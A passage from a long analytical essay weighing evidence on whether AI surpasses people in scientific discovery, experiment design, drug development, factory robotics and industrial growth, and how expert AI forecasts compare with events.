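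Some obvious targets are still unsolved, such as P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Fortnow believes it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with alone. He also admits that he badly underestimated AI. In 2022 he thought it was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, but less than five years later models were finding the proofs themselves.

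### Who chooses better experiments?

In most sciences, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts at this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so the comparison measured judgement about experiments rather than programming speed.

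The researchers measured how efficiently each participant used *experimental compute*, the computing that the experiments consumed. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task. If the best expert needed 100 hours of machine time to reach a result, a model with that efficiency would need about 43.

This is a demanding comparison because it uses the best expert on each task, not the average one. The best attempts may have come from different people, so perhaps no single expert did so well throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, models would have matched the best attempts only about three and a half months before they led by 2.3 times.

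However, eight tasks are a small sample, and all of them come from a field where experiments run on computers and give quick results. Efficiency is also different from reaching the best answer, since a person who wastes half the budget may still find an idea that the model would never have tried. Experts used to writing code may notice odd behaviour while doing so, and they would have lost that chance because the fixed coding agent wrote the code for them.

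The tasks also came with a question to investigate. TasteVal is good evidence of how well a model chooses the next experiment within a given project, which is a large part of a working scientist's day. But a model could be very good at this and still be poor at seeing which project matters, just as the models in Epoch AI's tests often missed the most important findings.

### Waiting for the laboratory

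AI has had one success in biology comparable to those in mathematics. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape experimentally could take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, about as accurate as many experimental results. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

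DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have studied one by one. AlphaFold could make these predictions quickly because it had learned from roughly 170,000 protein shapes that scientists had worked out through slow experiments over half a century. In fields without such a collection, a similar program would have had little to learn from.

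Researchers have since tested whether AI can propose hypotheses that hold up in experiments. In 2025, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain genetic parasites get into many different species of bacteria. The team had already found the answer but had not published it. Within two days, the system correctly suggested, as its top hypothesis, that the parasites use tails taken from different viruses. The researchers had needed years to reach and confirm this conclusion. However, one of their earlier papers already pointed in that direction, and the AI did none of the experiments that confirmed it.

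Also in 2025, the research organization FutureHouse described an AI system called Robin, which looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested experiments, people carried them out, and Robin analysed the data and suggested more. Its final candidate was ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe for another eye disease. The evidence came from cells in a dish, so nobody yet knows whether the drug would save a patient's sight.

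Robots can shorten the wait when a single experiment is quick. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tried more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making the protein fell by about 40 percent. But the goal was a single number that the robots could measure repeatedly, which makes this task much more like a game than most biology is.

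Widespread use of AI for science is weak evidence that AI is making discoveries. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) counts about 1.3 million people a week who discuss advanced science or mathematics with ChatGPT. Many of them are reading papers, fixing code or studying for a course, and a model can save them hours without finding anything new.

Medicines take the longest to test because they must be tried on patients. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company selected the molecule for development in early 2021. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those who took a placebo.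 Each of those two groups had fewer than 20 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

On September 9, 2026, the first patient received a dose in the drug's Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators usually require before approval. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which would be around 2030, about nine years after the company selected the molecule. The drug could still fail, as many do at this stage.

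By contrast, the timeline that Mowshowitz summarizes for the Riemann hypothesis spans less than six weeks, from a step that OpenAI published on October 6 to the complete proof on November 16. A drug's effects will not show up in patients' lungs any sooner because the molecule's designer is cleverer. This is the bottleneck problem again, although better molecules would still help, since a company whose drugs rarely failed would waste fewer of these years.

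None of this shows whether AI is better than a good biologist at coming up with ideas. Each project reported an idea that worked, or had not yet failed, but few reported how many equally plausible ideas would also have worked. In a fair comparison, a laboratory would test suggestions from people and from AI without knowing which were which. This would take far longer than TasteVal, because every suggestion would need its own experiments.

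### Is solving a problem enough?

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticized AI companies for pursuing famous problems. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), accepts that AI can now solve major problems. It argues that using such problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

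A story of Fortnow's in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) illustrates what the medallists mean. As a graduate student, he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof for his adviser. When he began to present it, the adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, which Fortnow could not give. Similarly, a proof checker can accept 17 million lines without giving the people who run it any intuition for why the proof works.

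The obvious reply is that Bostrom and others take superiority in science to mean discovering more than people can, and the medallists concede that machines are making major discoveries. A discovery can also be useful before anyone understands it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or a generalized form of it. For example, a fast test for prime numbers from 1976 was certain to be correct only on that assumption. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge's proof is of the generalized form. All those theorems therefore now hold without the assumption, even if nobody ever reads the proof.

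The reply only partly answers the objection, because understanding also leads to further discoveries. For any AI proof, Bloom asks whether we have learned something new about the problem. His answer for the unit distance result was "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that deep number theory is more useful in geometry than anyone had suspected. A proof that settled one question without suggesting any further ideas would contribute less to science, whether a human or an AI found it.

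So far, people have learned from several of these proofs fairly quickly. The website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". But within days of the refutation, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs written to be simple, and a month later Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described a simpler one. Experts also worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and one of them called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The full proof may take much longer to understand. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

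People posed all of the famous problems in this record, most of them long before machines could attempt them. Science also involves choosing questions that will occupy others for decades, and this is perhaps where Erdős and Riemann were most exceptional. Solving their problems faster does not test that ability. A better sign of it would be mathematicians setting aside their own questions to work on ones that a machine had generated.

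## Manufacturing: robots, factories and physical limits

A company that wants to sell a new washing machine has to design it, run a factory that makes thousands of good copies, and build more factories if it sells well. A superintelligence might surpass people at only some of these tasks. Design is mostly thinking, and software can simulate many designs. Running a factory also takes physical work by people or robots, and building new factories takes steel, electricity and time as well.

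There is less evidence about physical work than about proofs or persuasion, because trials are slow and expensive. Researchers can run thousands of online conversations at once, but a robot has to make each attempt in real time, and somebody has to put the objects back between attempts. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on robot control and found that they typically made only 10 to 20 attempts per condition and that none gave a margin of error. A robot that succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts might have a true success rate between just under 50 and about 85 percent. Manufacturers could supply better figures from their own production lines but rarely publish them.

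### Designing parts and chips

AI does best at design when a computer can predict how well the result will work. Ryan McClelland, a NASA engineer, gives software a bracket's loads and attachment points and gets back a shape up to two-thirds lighter than a conventional one. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit. Google's engineers confirmed that the simplified circuit still worked and added it to an upcoming AI chip.

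Showing that such systems beat good engineers is harder. In 2021, Google researchers reported that a program could arrange the large blocks on a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that an older technique and commercial software mostly did better. Google replied that Kahng's team had not first trained the program on other chips and had used far less computing power than Google had. Google uses the program's layouts in its own chips, so they evidently work, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's designs.

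In all these cases, people decided what the part had to do. A washing machine also has to withstand ten years of careless use, which is much harder to simulate than the stress on a bracket.

### Robots in factories

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026). Most repeat a fixed sequence of movements. A welding arm on a car line is faster and more accurate than any person, yet it needs almost no intelligence, because engineers have arranged the factory so that the same joint always arrives in the same place. Greater intelligence would add little to this kind of work, but it would help more where parts vary or conditions change.

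Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed robots that can handle some variation, task by task, for Epoch AI.

| Task | Speed compared with a person | Reliability | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Close to human for each item | Over 99%, according to roboticists | In commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 4 times slower | 95%, according to the robot's maker | Laboratory |
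| Unlocking a door or box with a key | About 5 times slower | About 52%, averaged over a set of similar challenges | Laboratory |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | No full attempt | A robot placed planks while a person drove the screws | Early research |

Researchers have found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and suggest that long hours make up for this. But a robot working 20 hours a day matches an eight-hour human shift only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower. A slower robot can still be profitable if it is cheap enough. The researchers worry more that most demonstrations don't show whether the skill carries over to a new lock, part or building.

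The best-known factory trial of a humanoid robot is at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, and BMW Group gives the same totals. Figure's targets were an 84-second cycle for three parts, over 99 percent correct placement and no human interventions. The report doesn't give the results for these targets, but the totals work out to about 150 seconds per cycle. The robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line, so it could have met the 84-second target while it was working.

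The head of a Chinese garment-machinery firm estimates that his prototype humanoid robot is 20 to 30 percent as efficient as a human worker, according to 钱江晚报's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了* (2026), a newspaper article on humanoids in factories. The robot took ten seconds to lay a piece of cloth on a table, and it needs different hands for different steps. Chinese manufacturers are buying humanoids anyway, partly because fewer young people want factory jobs.

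In Arkhangelskiy's own test, four publicly available models used a robot arm to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and people did the same job by steering the arm remotely. The best model took about seven times as long per item as people did, with each unrecoverable failure counted as four minutes. Since the people used the same arm and gripper, the models' slowness must come mainly from the software. Arkhangelskiy works for the company behind the benchmark, but the trials were blinded and the recordings are public.

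### General models in charge of robots

If software is the weak point, better general models might fix it. So far, models can work out what to do far more often than they can get a robot to do it. In *ROSWORLD* (2026), five models attempted 40 computer tasks each, once directly in software and once through each of two robots that had to deliver the inputs physically. The models succeeded in 185 of 200 attempts in software, 49 through a one-armed robot with a probe, and 47 through a robot with two arms and hands. In all but one of the rob
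successes, the same model also completed the task in software.

*RobotWorld* (2026) tested models on 84 tasks involving many kinds of robot. GPT-6 Astra did best, finishing 16, and all the models together finished 21. Each model tried each task only once, so the small differences between their scores mean little.

Progress from one model to the next can be large, however. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of this work, reports that a model of the previous generation succeeded 0.88 percent of the time on a benchmark called RoboDojo, while Astra succeeded 22.48 percent of the time with the same controls. The survey also warns that several simulations pause while the model computes. On the hard routes in one navigation test, eight models got through safely 19.8 percent of the time when the simulation paused and 0.7 percent when it kept running. At present, the largest models are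 often too slow to keep up with the physical world, whereas Bostrom supposed that a fast digital mind would find it painfully slow.

Some factory work involves no physical handling. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that an AI system had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that experienced operators had previously controlled by hand. The system ran one piece of equipment with a clear target, whereas a plant manager also has to deal with late suppliers and disputes between shifts. Nobody appears to have published a measured comparison of AI and human managers across a whole factory. The closest evidence is from Anthropic's office shop, whose AI manager lost money at first but improved with better models and procedures.

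### Laboratories that make materials

An automated laboratory combines design and production on a small scale. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, where robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from X-ray data and chose the next recipe. They reported that A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with their atoms in a less orderly arrangement. The robots worked as intended, but the software's analysis of the X-ray data was the weak step.

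Newer laboratories are faster. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described one that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a continuous stream and measures them without waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as the earlier method. Like the robots that cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent, it improves a recipe through rapid trials. Success with small amounts doesn't show that a machine can produce the material by the tonne. A large tank loses heat much more slowly than a small tube, so a reaction that works in the tube may fail in the tank, and engineers often have to run new experiments to scale it up.

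### Factories that build factories

Factories can't multiply very fast today, because each new one needs human workers, who can't be manufactured. If robots could do all the work, including making robots, that limit would disappear. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought called the result an *industrial explosion*. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the robots and their factories would copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

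Ten doublings multiply anything by 1,024, so a small difference in the time each one takes makes a huge difference to the outcome.

| Time to double | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 8 years (the stock of industrial robots, at 9 percent a year) | 80 years |
| 20 months | Almost 17 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 month | 10 months |

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated how quickly a fully automated economy could double its output, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, steel requires ore, coal and electricity, machinery requires steel, and steelworks require machinery. Binder assumed that robots and computing power replaced all workers and that all output went into expansion, then found the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow. At that rate, output doubled roughly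 every year, with no new technology beyond the automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's series on the subject, allows production methods to change and finds a doubling time of four to eight months.

Starting from today's economy would take longer, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

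### What sets the doubling time

In a simplified version of the calculation, the doubling time in years is

0.69 ÷ (r × s)

where r is the fraction of its own equipment and buildings that industry could add in a year, after replacing whatever wore out, and s is the share of that surplus that goes into expansion. With r at 0.8 and s at 1, output doubles in about ten months. If half the surplus goes to things people want to consume, it takes about 21 months, close to Binder's own figure of 20.

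One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that governments might use the output for an arms race, which has no natural limit. That is possible, but the growth rate would then depend on politics as well as engineering.

The price of robots matters little. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks of continuous work. In Part 1, the doubling time is still just over two years when both the robots and their computing are ten times as expensive. If a robot is seven times slower than a person, a factory could therefore buy seven of them. But seven robots may not fit around one welding station, and slow work there also reduces the output of the expensive machines around it. If slow assembly halved the output of every plant, r would fall by at least half, and the doubling time would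 at least double.

Factories also take time to build. Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days, but most take one to two years. When everything else doubles every ten months, equipment tied up in a two-year construction project misses more than one doubling. Part 1 assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. With those delays and an allowance for poorer ores, it estimates a doubling time of between nine and about 14 months, depending on how intensively factories run.

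Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper is more of a problem. Miners dug ore with about 2 percent copper in 1900 and dig ore with about 0.5 percent today. An economy ten times as large would need ore with about 0.15 percent, which takes about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below roughly 0.1 percent, the copper is locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium wire could replace much of the copper. Oil would run short sooner, after the economy had grown about fourfold, and Binder estimates that switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

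These estimates stop at ten times today's economy, just over three doublings. At a thousand times today's scale, with the same energy for each unit of output, heat alone would be a serious problem. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. A thousand times that, spread over the Earth's surface, is about 39 watts per square metre, roughly ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. An economy that large would have to become far more efficient, run on sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, or move much of its industry into space.

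Binder argues that if robots could do 19 tasks in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people, because everyone could move to the remaining task. This works only if they have the skills for that task, which is the hardest assumption to check. A former cashier can't align the mirrors of a chip-making machine, and learning to do so could take years even with a superb AI teacher. The last tasks to be automated might well be ones that need such scarce skills.

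*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. A forum user who reposted it commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables can show how fast factories could multiply once robots do all the work, but not when robots will be able to do it.

### AI chips as a measured case

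The fastest large industrial build-up of recent years is in AI chips. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold a year in 2023.

People run this industry, so human management doesn't rule out a doubling time under a year when enough money is available. But computing power grows faster than factory output, because each generation of chips is better than the last. If better designs supplied 40 percent more computing power a year from the same factory output, for example, that output would have grown about 1.8-fold. The industry is also small compared with the rest of the economy, so it can draw electricity, memory chips and construction workers from other industries, which it couldn't do if the whole economy were doubling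 at once.

Readers of Part 1 disagreed about whether chips would hold back an industrial explosion. Binder doubted they would, because chip factories are a small share of the equipment needed and a growing economy could build more of them early. A sceptic answered that more money may not make such a complex industry grow faster, and that the shortage might appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and it ships a few dozen a year. Older chips don't need these machines, so a robot economy might manage by using more of them.

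### Fukuyama's objection

In October 2025, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that a shortage of intelligence isn't holding back economic growth. People together already have more brainpower than ever before. A machine might plan a better mousetrap, but someone still has to make it, and new products come from a long cycle of building, failing and redesigning. He thinks no superintelligence could replace that cycle by simulating how materials behave.

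Better prediction can replace most of the physical trials for some aircraft parts. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, and only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later, because computer simulation had improved so much. But in 2013, soon after the 787 entered service, regulators grounded it because its batteries overheated, a fault that had not shown up in simulations or tests.

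Binder's calculation avoids the problem of trial and error because it assumes more factories of the kinds that already exist, with no new products. On this view, the supply of workers has limited growth, and AI would matter because it could supply more of them. Fukuyama had already objected that 10 percent growth would soon exhaust land, water and energy. The estimates for copper and oil suggest that shortages would slow the first few doublings without stopping them, though he could be right about later ones.

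His best example is clean water. Engineers know how to build a city water system, but residents don't want higher bills, unions fear for jobs, and in some places armed gangs profit from selling water. Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion without preventing it, because factories can go wherever a government allows them. But water pipes have to go where the people are, so a city can't get around local opposition this way. A machine skilled at negotiation might find a deal that satisfied the unions and the finance minister, but the persuasion experiments suggest that winning arguments is easier than getting a whole city to act.

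The economist Noah Smith takes a similar view on his blog, Noahpinion. He thinks people have already invented machines smarter than themselves, "and yet…the world remains much the same", with slightly more long-distance truck drivers employed than a decade ago. Fukuyama would predict this, but we would also expect it if machines had recently become good at thinking and were still bad at handling objects.

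### Building atom by atom

The shortest doubling times depend on *molecular manufacturing*, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and developed further in *Nanosystems* (1992). Tiny machines would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and join them into larger structures, including copies of themselves. Bacteria already do something like this, and some copy themselves in about 20 minutes.

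Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that such machines could never work as general-purpose builders. He thought that their "fingers", being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens and too sticky to release the atoms they carried. Drexler answered in 2003 that he had proposed no such fingers, and that enzymes in living cells build molecules without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, where they can't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler's designs are meant to operate in a vacuum, so Smalley's reply didn't refute them, but it made living cells weak evidence that the designs would work.

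A US National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of the molecular manufacturing systems Drexler proposed, and it called for experiments. Since 1989, researchers have been able to place single atoms with the tip of a microscope probe. At one atom a second, a single probe would need more than 10^15 years to place the atoms in a gram of carbon. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on enormous numbers of machines working at once, and nobody has yet demonstrated one that can build another.

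## Expert forecasts and how they have fared

In October 2023, a team led by Katja Grace emailed about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, offering each $50 to answer questions about when machines would outperform people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part, about 15 percent of those the emails reached. Some of their forecasts are already out of date.

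### Every task, or every occupation?

Some participants estimated when *high-level machine intelligence* would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the researchers called *full automation of labour*. The researchers told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

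The forecasts put full automation decades after high-level machine intelligence, although it should come no later. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance: every task | Year with a 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap has appeared in all three surveys, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Each participant saw only one of the two questions, so none had to notice the contradiction. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For this to explain a 69-year gap, researchers would have to expect a war or other disaster to set science back by decades. The word "occupations"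 may also have made some participants think of physical work that they otherwise overlooked, and some may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

The order of the questions seems a likelier cause. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, participants had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. So they already had a hard-to-automate occupation in mind. The phrase "every task" covers that occupation too, but doesn't bring it to mind. Researchers could test this by leaving out the examples for half the participants.

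Another change of wording moved the dates a long way. Half the participants gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their answers put the 50 percent point 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of it within 10, 20 and 40 years, which put the 50 percent point 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

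Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning thousands of answers into one date takes further judgement. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50 percent. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers are sure of 2035 and 49 are sure of 2100. The average curve passes 50 percent in 2035, but if two of the 51 switch to 2100, it passes in 2100. Real answers are more spread out, so the date moves less, but people still disagree too much for 2047 to be a consensus.

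### Four forecasts compared with events

The team also asked about 39 individual tasks, and around 250 people gave estimates for each one. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try.

| Task | When researchers in 2023 saw a 50% chance | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Done in 2026 |
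| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Still to come |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Within ten years | Arguably done in 2019 |
| Write a story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | Within ten years | Unsettled |

The mathematics forecast was wrong by 24 years. The task was for a machine to take a list of famous problems and solve one without further human help, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't strictly qualify, because a mathematician guided it for months. But the model that disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about unit distances was working through a collection of his problems, which is very close to the task in the forecast.

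According to Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, over 1,000 researchers surveyed later, in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the unit distance problem (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The unit distance result came about a year and a half after the survey.

Robots are still far from being able to wire a house. In the robot demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed in early 2026, a person had to drive the screws into flat-pack furniture. An electrician works in cramped spaces in houses that all differ slightly, and a mistake can start a fire. The forecast of 2040 may be about right.

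The poker forecast is odd because Pluribus had beaten professionals four years before the survey. Grace and colleagues kept all the tasks from 2016, whether or not machines had since managed them. A participant could reasonably have thought that Pluribus had not completed the task, since it started every hand with the same number of chips, while a tournament player's stack changes from hand to hand. But some participants may not have known about Pluribus, which was outside most of their specialities.

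The best-seller forecast is hard to check because sales depend on the author's name and the publisher's marketing as well as the writing. An openly AI-written novel might also sell as a curiosity, or fail because readers avoid books written by AI.

Researchers' clearest mistake was about the order in which machines would master tasks. They expected a machine to wire a house ten years before it solved a famous problem in mathematics, but the mathematics came first. They made a similar judgement when they named occupations that would be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common choice, with 91 answers, followed by scientific jobs with 77. No building trade was among the five most common categories.

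The researchers probably judged difficulty partly by how few people can do something. Far more people become electricians than settle questions that Erdős left open. For a machine, difficulty depends more on whether there is plenty of material to learn from and a quick way to check each attempt, and mathematics offers much more of both than wiring does. The researchers may also have named their own kind of work because they know its difficulties best.

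### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts such as computer scientists and economists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

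The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' medians together imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Grace's respondents gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 of machines that could also do all physical work, which ought to take longer. The panel's date depends on a vote as well as on the technology, and the two groups contain different people, so it is unclear whether the wording or the group produced the difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that prediction markets and models based on computing power give dates in the 2030s.

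Questions about future votes are easy to misread. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its LEAP panel, it reported that experts saw a 23 percent chance of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030. But the question asked what share of the panel would later pick that scenario as the best match for actual progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23 percent. Readers pointed this out, and a comment below the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks it for correcting its report.

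Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts on the panel gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI had done it by the end of 2026, with the results on fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis, which gives the two forecasts Brier scores of about 0.04 and 0.49 (lower is better). The same groups expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 50 and 10 percent, respectively, of the sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040. It is too early to score those forecasts.

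### Forecasts of superintelligence

Only one question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) concerned superintelligence itself, and 282 people answered it. They assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and estimated the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" after that. The median answers were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty.

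The question defines "vastly better" as either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine that only matched good human professionals would qualify if it could do the work of every profession for a thousandth of the price. The answers are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that experts expect machines of superior ability. They have barely changed since 2016, when the medians were 10 and 50 percent, although the expected date for high-level machine intelligence has moved 14 years earlier.

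Older surveys asked about less capable machines. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave such machines even odds of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. Grace's respondents gave a similar date for a far more demanding standard, so expectations had risen even though the dates were similar.

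Some forecasters now expect AI capabilities to rise much faster. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI systems would surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI systems. They changed their forecast after the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecast is the opinion of a small team, and surpassing humans at AI research would not by itself make AI better than humans at wiring houses or running a ministry.

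### Too slow or too fast?

Todd compared several groups' recent forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026, and four of them were misses. The misses were forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code by 2025, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The forecast that came true was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

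The ledger and Todd can both be right. The ledger covers the most prominent predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats the same delay as a small error. The dates chosen also affect the results. By 2026, a forecast for 2050 can be proved wrong only if the event has already happened. Checking long-range forecasts after three years can therefore reveal only those that were too late, which makes forecasters look too cautious. Checking forecasts for 2025 can reveal errors in both directions, and it catches most of the forecasts that were too early.

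Forecasts for the end of 2026 are therefore a better test, and they mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR put one model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

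Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. This may be because thinking is only one of several things that limit production, or because companies need more time to use the new models.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The response rate of 15 percent could have biased the results, though Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the effect is probably small. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Only about one in ten said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A comparable survey by O'Donovan and others had a response rate of 4 percent.

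But researchers in industry were only 61 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. The dates people gave did not clearly differ by citation count. The shortage of industry researchers could matter more, because they may know about unreleased systems and their employers profit when people expect rapid progress.

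Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar divide when they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.

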